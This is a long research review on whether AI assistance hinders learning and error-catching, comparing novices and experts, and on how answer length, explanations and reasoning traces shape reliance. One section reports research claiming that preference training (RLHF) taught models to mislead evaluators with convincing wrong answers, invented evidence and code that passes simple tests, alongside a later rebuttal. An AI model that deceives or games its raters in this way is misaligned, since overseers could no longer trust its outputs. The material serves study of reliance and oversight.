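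Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that programmers learned less when they had AI help. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI users averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when checking an AI's work. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

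These programmers were new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been writing code for at least seven years. People at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI.

The two experiments' results probably differ because AI replaced different kinds of work. With AI, Contractor and Reyes's students spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and the test covered what they had read. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who used AI avoided mistakes that would have taught them something. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. The instructions and pay also differed. The students knew their task was to learn and could win money for correct answers. The programmers received a flat fee and were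 told to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to how most people use AI at work.

In both experiments, people who used AI to understand something differed greatly from people who used it to get the work done. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
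| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% |

The two highest scorers began by having the AI write the code, as did the people who handed everything over to it. They learned more because they then asked questions about the code, so a full answer need not prevent learning if the reader keeps working on it. The people who relied on the AI for checking took the longest and scored the lowest.

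The average for the twelve people in the top three rows, weighted by group size, was about 69 percent, almost the same as for the people who had no AI. Asking for explanations seems to have prevented the loss but produced little gain.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar split in students' chat logs. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. Students who had the AI do the work handed in much better first essays, but the improvement was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. Their test scores were then 0.19 standard deviations above those of students without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who had asked for explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above students without AI.

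Neither experiment assigned people a way of using the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. For example, a programmer who already understands concurrent code may find it easier to ask a good question about it. The six groups are also very small. The results offer a plausible explanation of when people learn from using AI, and junior developers' own accounts give it some support. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they were gaining speed by using AI but learning less deeply than they would by reading and by trial and error.

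### Good work from people who might miss an error

Better work does not show that the person who produced it could have spotted a mistake in it. The scores in Cruces and colleagues' study do not distinguish participants who read the diagnosis and agreed with it from those who pasted it in unread. Customer ratings also do not show whether a support worker knew why a suggested reply was correct.

To measure judgement, researchers have to include wrong answers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did so with the brand case, and the AI users did worse than people working alone. But all the participants were professional consultants, so the result does not show how novices would have done. Using AI might have lowered novices' performance less, because fewer of them would have found the right brand unaided, or they might have been even less likely to question the AI.

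The main experiments also compared AI with no AI. Their results are a good reason not to withhold AI from novices, but the experiments did not test whether novices would do worse with shorter answers or with answers that left them some of the work. Balepur and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a coding agent with a chatbot limited to short snippets. The agent led to better websites and the chatbot to better understanding, so the better choice depends on whether a student needs a website or needs to learn how to build one.

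Records of how people use AI at work are unlikely to settle the question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records reveal much more about people using skills they already have than about people gaining new ones. Experiments can measure learning directly, but Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour and Contractor and Reyes's about a week, while a junior programmer may take years to learn to check the AI's code.

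## The case that experts are misled too

Both arguments so far depend on experts catching most of an AI's errors (80 percent in the worked examples). People who hold a third view doubt that knowledge helps that much. They argue that fluent, well-argued text sways almost everyone, and that experts make the added mistake of rejecting good advice because they trust their own judgement too much. On this view, how people work with an AI matters more than what they know, so a company that taught only its junior staff to check AI output would leave its senior staff just as exposed.

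The cases of Schwartz and the consultants whom GPT-4 misled show only that experts sometimes fail. The third view needs evidence that knowledge protects people very little, or that it brings new errors that cancel out the benefit.

### Fluent answers and persuasive falsehoods

Most participants in *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), a Dutch study, missed a chatbot's errors about *The Lord of the Rings*, even though they had all passed a quiz on it. Eloquence seems to have offset the errors, since users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

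The equal ratings are weaker evidence that experts are misled than they seem. If people had rewarded eloquence and ignored accuracy, the eloquent system should have been rated higher, so they presumably gave the curt one some credit for being right. Passing a quiz about a novel is also a modest test of expertise, since a fan can know the plot well and still be vague about the dates and family trees that a chatbot might get wrong. Because everyone had passed the quiz, the study cannot show whether people who knew less would have missed even more errors.

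A case for something false can persuade people as well as a case for something true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to argue either for or against the theory. With its usual safeguards removed, it raised belief in the theories as effectively as it lowered it. People also rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy more favourably than the one that argued against it.

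Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that wrong advice can make people both less accurate and more confident. They ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who got wrong answers from an AI answered correctly about a third as often and were more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026).

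In both cases, though, people had little knowledge to check the AI against. The conspiracy experiments used theories that people were unsure about, and almost no one would know the colour of a shirt in a film from 2002. The results show that a confident AI can sway people who don't already know the answer, which is also what we would expect if novices were at special risk.

### Experts who reject good advice

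The evidence that experts rely too little on advice is older and more direct. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, review research in which professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In another study, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found weighing the AI's recommendations so burdensome that they left them out of their final judgements.

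All of this research predates ChatGPT. The experts were judging a forecast or a diagnosis, which they could compare directly with their own, rather than several pages of argument or code. A long answer might make them even less patient, or it might persuade them.

Wolczynski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only a randomly chosen subset. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on, although all of it was sound. Withholding some of the advice made these people more willing to accept the rest, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. It tended to have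 the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less knowledgeable.

The advice was always sound, so every rejection was a mistake, and the experiment cannot show whether the same stubbornness would have protected people from bad advice. It also measured how expert people felt, not how much they knew. Wolczynski and colleagues argue from earlier research that this feeling is the main reason people reject advice. Novices who think highly of their own abilities might therefore reject advice as the experts did, while modest experts might be more willing to accept it.

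Underreliance also costs experts less than it costs novices, as long as the experts are good at the task. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, a person rejects a share *r* of its right answers, and the person then answers those questions alone, with accuracy *u*. The loss is

*ar*(1 − *u*)

An expert who gets 85 percent of questions right alone loses less by rejecting correct AI answers than a novice who gets 40 percent right. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and each person rejects a fifth of its correct answers, the expert loses 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the novice loses 9.6, because the expert can usually replace a rejected answer with another correct one. For experts' underreliance on AI to be as serious as novices' errors, experts would have to reject far more good advice or be much worse at the task than people assume.

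### Tutors who did no better than other people

*AI Knows Best?* is the most detailed of the studies that compare people by expertise. The researchers collected short messages in which tutors praised a student for solving a maths problem. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, all completed a short lesson on effective praise and then judged whether each message was effective.

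Everyone judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of several conditions with AI. Sometimes the AI gave only its verdict, and sometimes it added written reasoning or highlighted phrases in the message. Its verdict was right for 16 of every 20 messages.

| | Correct overall | Wrong on messages the AI misjudged | Wrong on messages the AI judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 70% | 52% | 25% |
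| Tutors, verdict only | 70% | 66% | 21% |
| Tutors, verdict and reasoning | 73% | 75% | 16% |
| Others, no AI | 71% | 54% | 22% |
| Others, verdict only | 74% | 76% | 13% |
| Others, verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 12% |

In the rows with AI, the third column is overreliance and the last is underreliance. Written reasoning made people more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, which increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Written reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, and it lengthened the average judgement from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 12.

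No group matched the 80 percent the AI would have scored alone. Non-tutors who saw both reasoning and highlighting came closest, at 77 percent. On average, people lowered their scores by overruling the AI, and tutors lowered theirs more than non-tutors did.

Even without AI, people misjudged more than half of the messages that the AI got wrong, so these messages were hard. When people saw only the AI's verdict, their error rate on these messages was higher than without AI, by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the others. With written reasoning, it was higher by 23 points for tutors and 26 for the others. On these figures, a well-argued explanation removed most of the tutors' advantage in resisting bad advice, as the third view predicts. But when the AI also highlighted phrases alongside its reasoning, the tutors were again clearly harder to mislead, so the narrowing may have been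 chance.

A bigger problem is that the tutors were not really experts at this task. Without AI, they did no better than the others. Thirteen of every 20 messages were effective, so someone who called them all effective would have scored 65 percent, only about 5 points below the tutors. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. The study is therefore weak evidence about experts, but it shows that people with some training and experience may overrule an AI without being any better at the task than laypeople.

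The non-tutors' higher scores also depended on the AI being right four times out of five. If each group had still accepted and rejected verdicts at the rates it did in the study, the tutors would have been more accurate if the AI had been right less than about 57 percent of the time. In practice, people might notice that such an AI was unreliable, although the researchers made this harder by ensuring that the AI's first five verdicts were right.

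### Skill at working with AI

If subject knowledge protects people so little, perhaps skill with AI protects them more. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, call this skill *AI interaction competence*: writing precise requests, checking and filtering the answers, and refining the result over several exchanges.

One study followed 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them undergraduate engineers, as they taught themselves about language models. The students first took an exam on machine learning and language models, then studied for at least three hours a day for three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. On the final exam, which consisted mainly of 28 multiple-choice questions, the ChatGPT users averaged 56 percent and the others 48 percent.

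Students with higher AI interaction competence gained significantly more from ChatGPT. Neither their grades nor their scores on the first exam significantly predicted how much they gained. Students who began with little knowledge benefited more than the rest, but only if their competence was high. Anand and Idan conclude that skill with AI has replaced prior knowledge in determining who benefits.

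That goes further than their results allow. They report which effects were statistically significant but not how large they were, so the reader cannot tell how much more a highly competent student gained. The non-significant result for prior knowledge (*p* = 0.2) also does not show that prior knowledge made no difference. In a more exploratory analysis of the same data, Anand and Idan found that the students who knew least got no obvious extra benefit from ChatGPT. They suggest that these students may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a misleading explanation.

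It is also unclear how they measured competence. They list it among the things students rated for themselves in a survey before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour instead. They do not explain what behaviour they used or how they scored it. If the scores were self-ratings, that is a serious problem, because Verí found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely correlate with tests of it.

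The choice of subject makes the result even harder to interpret, because the students were using a language model to learn about language models. Someone who had used ChatGPT a lot would probably know something about its weaknesses and how to prompt it, and therefore about the subject of the exam. Competence correlated moderately with measured knowledge (0.46). If the students had been learning organic chemistry, it would have been much easier to separate first-time AI users from novices in the subject.

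Anand and Idan also gave some of the less knowledgeable ChatGPT users a roadmap of topics to study in a sensible order. These students averaged 45 percent on the final exam, against 38 percent for similar students without it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day did not help. The roadmap seemed to help students with low AI interaction competence the most. But a list of what matters in a subject, in the right order, is itself a small piece of subject knowledge, so if it can make up for a lack of skill with AI, subject knowledge still matters.

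Other evidence on whether skill with AI matters more than knowledge is mixed. Ma, Koedinger and Wu's results favour technical experience, while in Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers' quiz scores varied widely with how they used the AI. All three studies measured grades or test scores, and none measured whether people skilled at working with AI caught more of its mistakes.

### Whether experts err as often, or in the same way

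Much of the evidence for the third view covers only people who know the subject, and much of the evidence that novices are at special risk covers only novices. Even if many experts made mistakes, novices might have made more.

In studies that compared the groups, the more experienced people were usually harder to mislead. The tutors followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than the others did in every condition with AI, though the difference was not always significant. In the radiology research that Wolczynski and colleagues review, novices were more susceptible to incorrect recommendations. So the studies that best support the claim that experts rely on AI too little also suggest that experts are less prone than novices to relying on it too much.

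Novices and experts may also reason differently when they go wrong. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, asked 30 university students for their opinions on eight issues in the news. Half of the students studied chemical or environmental engineering, and half of the issues, such as long-lasting industrial chemicals, required knowledge of those fields. The students read five short texts on each issue, some written by people and some by AI, and could then change their opinions. Those without the relevant background had trouble reasoning through the evidence, relied on the texts' conclusions, and tended to keep their initial opinions.

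Novices can therefore be stubborn too, so it is too simple to say that they accept everything while experts reject too much. Li and colleagues had checked all the texts for accuracy, so they did not test whether chemical engineers would have caught an error. But a reader who can assess only the conclusion has no way to notice errors in the steps leading to it. Experts can follow those steps, although they sometimes don't bother.

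This difference affects what would help. An experienced programmer who skims the spending program and misses the line about refunds might need only a reminder to test the program. The same reminder might not help the beginner, who may not realise that refunds need testing or know what the total should be. The consultants were more like the experienced programmer. Most of those who worked without AI found the right brand, so most of those whom GPT-4 misled could probably have solved the case themselves.

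The third view is more convincing as an argument against general warnings to distrust AI. Even when shown the AI's correct verdict, the tutors got about one message in five wrong, and more suspicion would probably have led to more errors. The technology specialists at IG spoiled usable drafts by trying to improve them. People like these need to be able to tell which answers deserve suspicion, and that depends at least partly on knowing the subject.

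## Does length itself make errors harder to catch?

A long answer can mislead readers in two ways. It may contain too many claims to check, and readers who tire or start to skim will catch a smaller share of the errors. Its length may also make readers think it reflects more knowledge, so they accept it more readily whether or not it is right.

The best remedy depends on why the beginner misses errors. If the forty-line spending program is too much for them to check, splitting it into four pieces and giving them time to test each one might be enough. If its length has convinced them that it's right, extra time won't help, because they won't use that time to check.

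Experiments can partly separate the effects of persuasion and burden. Persuasion should make people more confident in right and wrong answers alike. Burden should make people less accurate, but not necessarily more confident. Extra text could also make errors easier to catch. The invented court decision *Varghese* was long enough to contradict itself, and a careful reader could have used the contradiction to expose it.

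### Longer explanations and higher confidence

The best evidence for persuasion comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 301 Americans read AI answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of AI models that runs from high-school to professional level. The researchers chose 350 questions in ten subjects for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Other participants saw trivia questions, drawn from 336 that a version of GPT-4o had answered in a few words. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time, PaLM 2 50 percent and GPT-4o 63 percent. Each participant judged 40 answers.

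The researchers also measured the model's confidence in each answer, but didn't show participants the numbers. A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next, so for a multiple-choice question the researchers took the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

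The *calibration gap* is the difference between how confident people are in a model's answers and how confident the model itself is. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were right. If group *m* contains *nₘ* of the *N* answers, the calibration error is

Σ (*nₘ* / *N*) × |average confidence in group *m* − share right in group *m*|

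The error was much larger when calculated from people's confidence than from the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were.

The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model and how well its readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The discrimination score is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

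A reader can do well on calibration but badly on discrimination. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 60 percent confident in another ten, of which 6 are right. Her calibration error is 22.5 percentage points, all of it from the first group. Her discrimination score is 0.5, counting ties as half, because 60 percent of the answers are right in both groups. If she lowered her confidence in the first group to 60 percent, her calibration would be perfect, but her confidence still wouldn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

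With the explanations that the models wrote by default, people's discrimination was only a little better than chance.

| | Score from the model's confidence | Score from people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These figures come from the 122 participants who saw the default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave the answer and the level of certainty but no reasons.

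People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. The data were about 25 times more likely if the longer explanations raised confidence than if they made no difference. But the discrimination score, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest style, and the statistical test favoured no difference. The extra length therefore made people more confident but no better at judging the answers, as we would expect if length persuades people.

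Both scores are lower than those for the default explanations, presumably because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence, so the wording was often misleading. The model also wrote each explanation from scratch rather than padding the short ones, so the long ones may have contained more reasons. Good reasons, though, should have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

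The stated level of certainty strongly affected people's confidence at every length. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matches its confidence by selecting from their data only the judgements in which the explanation's wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Both gaps were narrower among these judgements than with the default explanations.

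No one used such an assistant, and people who read "I am not sure" every day might learn to ignore it. The matching also did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they could tell that an answer was probably wrong without being able to find a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

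### Catching errors in short, medium and long answers

People who feel more confident do not necessarily miss more errors. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested error-catching more directly with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. One question was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies relied on an assumption about democracies in the past.

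Every answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds afterwards.

| | Judged correctly when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | Judged correctly when the AI was right (95% interval) |
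|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

This pattern may arise because short answers give readers too little to compare the conclusion with, while long ones give them too much to keep in mind. Friedman and colleagues suggest there may be a "sweet spot" in the middle.

The evidence for a difference between lengths is thin. The intervals are wide, and the one for medium-length wrong answers overlaps with both of the others. There were only seven wrong answers across the three length bands, so a single obvious contradiction could have made errors at one length look much easier to catch. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others but apparently not for some people being better judges, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

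The "long" answers were also short by most standards. Most people could read 150 words in under a minute, whereas checking forty lines of code might take a beginner half an hour. The planted error was always in the conclusion, so readers could find it by comparing the last line with what came before. One participant wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". In a real answer, the mistake could be anywhere, and later steps might follow logically from it.

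People did worse than chance on both short and long wrong answers. They mostly agreed with a conclusion that the reasoning above it did not support. The effort of reading is a poor explanation for this in a 42-word answer, so many of them may have trusted the AI's conclusion.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Adding an explanation to a bare answer makes the largest proportional change in length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI supplied an answer, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

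| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

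Adding an explanation made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it included one. People who don't ask lose one of the easiest ways to discover the mistake.

People do not seem to have spent much time on the explanations. The one for Theta's correct answer about Brazil is about 80 words long, or roughly 20 seconds of reading at an ordinary pace. Yet when there were no sources, explanations added an average of only about 2 seconds per question when Theta was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. Either people skimmed, or reading the explanation replaced some of the thinking they would otherwise have done.

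Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. In about three-quarters of the cases where sources were available, people clicked on none of them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who did not. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which is not true of all the sources that AI systems give.

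Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with these three explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the other nine.

So more text can help readers catch an error, although even here most people accepted it. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and because there were only three, the difference may partly reflect the questions in which they happened to occur. The contradictory statements were also close together, while in a long answer they might be pages apart.

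An explanation can be worth including even if it makes errors harder to catch. If people kept agreeing with Theta at the rates in the table, sources alone would produce the most correct answers when Theta was right less than about 57 percent of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better, because the explanation would lead people to accept more right answers than wrong ones.

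### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Some of the longest texts that AI systems show people are *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes out before its final answer. Some products show the whole trace and others show a summary. A trace does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, but readers may assume it does.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably not check it. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw one of five things: the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

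| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The table only partly supports this conclusion. Full traces made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47 percent among people who saw no explanation, the highest of any group, compared with 42 percent with the full trace and 41 percent with arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument fits their conclusion best, since it increased acceptance of both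 right and wrong answers.

They also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summaries did this too, to a smaller degree. Each group had 25 people, so the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided explanations could easily be due to chance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that giving people arguments on both sides reduced overreliance when they checked factual claims, but that they did not do significantly better with both sides than with a search engine. If length were the main problem, adding a second argument should have made things worse. The content of the extra text may therefore matter more than its length.

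In a larger experiment, seeing full traces lowered people's scores, but the design makes it hard to tell why. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. They could use an AI that was right on five of the ten. People solved 6.18 problems on average when they saw only the AI's answers, 6.11 when they also saw a summary of its reasoning, and 5.46 when they saw a full trace.

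The full traces came from a smaller model than the one the other two groups used, because the larger model's traces are hidden. The researchers chose problems on which both models gave equally accurate answers, but participants could also chat freely with the AI, and the smaller model may have been less helpful in those chats. People who saw the full trace also had to press a button to see the final answer. Any of these differences could have lowered their scores.

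People who saw full traces did worse than people who saw only answers, but didn't realise it. They thought they had solved 7.91 problems, almost the same as the 7.92 estimated by people who saw only answers. They also did not report a significantly heavier workload.

Comparing summaries with bare answers is fairer, because the same model wrote both. The summaries left scores almost unchanged but significantly raised people's trust in the AI. Steyvers and colleagues also found that extra text improved people's opinion of the AI but not their judgement.

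Layout can also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, usually with about four steps. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts. But they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they more often judged correct reasoning to be wrong in the formats they preferred. Their preferences are therefore a poor guide to which formats help them check an answer.

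### Why assistants write at length

Yet people's preferences are a large part of how developers train assistants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the basic steps are:

1. Developers take a model that can already write reasonable answers and have it produce two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices.
3. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices by giving each answer a score.
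4. They adjust the first model so that its answers receive higher scores.

A common version of the third step assumes that if answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose people pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.4 higher. In the fourth step, the assistant gets that extra 0.4 every time it writes a longer answer, even though people chose the shorter one 40 percent of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant. Developers usually limit this by penalising the assistant for moving too far from its starting version.

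Raters may also reward length even if they don't prefer long answers. If they are short of time and can't check an answer, its length and detail are among the few things they can still assess. This puts them in much the same position as a novice, and the assistant learns from their ratings to satisfy readers who didn't check.

Singhal and colleagues gave an early example of such a habit in 2023. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that Singhal's team trained an assistant with a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and that the assistant wrote lengthy answers of lower quality. Kim and colleagues think a preference for detail also explains why assistants rarely give an answer without an explanation.

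Preference training is one possible cause. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another, which is that once a model has written down an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. That would be part of the reason explanations sound more certain than the model's own probabilities justify. Length is also useful, and developers first had models write out their reasoning because it made the answers more accurate. But a model can reason before it replies, so the reader does not have to see all of it.

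People who compare assistants have tried to remove the advantage of length from their rankings. One method adds the difference in length to the formula above as a separate term. If *L*(A) and *L*(B) are the lengths of the two answers, the exponent becomes

−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *b*(*L*(A) − *L*(B)))

The evaluators estimate *b* from the choices people made, then rank the assistants by *r* alone, as if all their answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two well-known rankings, added corrections like this in 2024.

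A correction like this stops a developer from climbing the ranking just by making answers longer. It does not shorten the answers people receive unless developers also change the training. It may also penalise an assistant whose answers are longer for a good reason, such as including a test the reader can run. If raters chose a long answer without noticing an error in it, their choice still counts in its favour after the adjustment.

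Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that this kind of training could do worse than encourage wordiness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

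Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made people more likely to approve their wrong answers. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people who check code tend to write simple tests. The researchers did not test whether length made the answers more convincing.

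Later work casts serious doubt on the explanation for the change. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and gave the models unusual opportunities to earn rewards without doing the task. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

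They reran only one experiment, so ordinary training may still sometimes make wrong answers more convincing, but the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that it does. The argument that preference training encourages length doesn't depend on those figures. It requires only that raters like longer answers and that a reward model learns to predict their choices.

### Length and knowledge in the same experiment

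There is fairly good evidence that longer explanations make readers in general more confident without improving their judgement. There is much less evidence that people catch a smaller share of the errors as an answer gets longer. The experiments that come closest to testing this either used answers of 150 words or fewer, or changed several other things along with the length.

There is even less evidence on whether length is a particular problem for novices, because few studies vary both length and expertise. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer. Friedman and colleagues gave all their professionals the same reasoning test and did not separate the results by how good people were at it. Steyvers and colleagues did compare people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly with people who did not. For GPT-3.5's answers, their discrimination scores were 0.60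 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. But these were self-ratings, and the researchers did not report whether length affected the two groups differently.

Palod and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They asked participants, before showing them each of the AI's answers, whether they knew how to solve the problem. When people said they could not solve it, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 47 percent of the time, and those who saw the full trace did so 59 percent of the time. When people said they knew the answer, accuracy was 80 percent with the answer alone and 64 percent with the trace.

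Taken at face value, the figures show that the long text helped the people who knew least and hindered those who knew most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers were at special risk. One possible reason is that people who knew the answer could compare it with the AI's, while the others had only the text to go on. But the researchers expected the participants to find these problems too hard, so the figures for those who knew the answer probably rest on few judgements and justify little more than running a proper test.

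To test the effect of length, researchers would give novices and experts the same answer at several lengths, with the same errors in different places, and measure their knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. If length misleads novices more than experts, the share of errors novices catch should fall faster as the answer grows. If it misleads both equally, the two shares should fall at the same rate. The longest version would need to run to several pages or several hundred lines of code, so that it is long even for experts.

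## Does knowing the subject protect people?

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published one of the few studies that compare experts and novices on a long piece of AI work with a serious hidden error. They gave 20 professionals, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, a test that a large software company had used to hire data scientists. Job applicants had several days and no AI, while the study's participants had 30 minutes and a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

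They had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and submit it as a notebook, a document that combines code, its results and commentary. The notebook had to recommend a method, run from start to finish, show example predictions and discuss what the company should consider before using the model. But the data did not record who had left. The instructions stated this and made dealing with the gap part of the task.

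### How the agent's accuracy came to mean nothing

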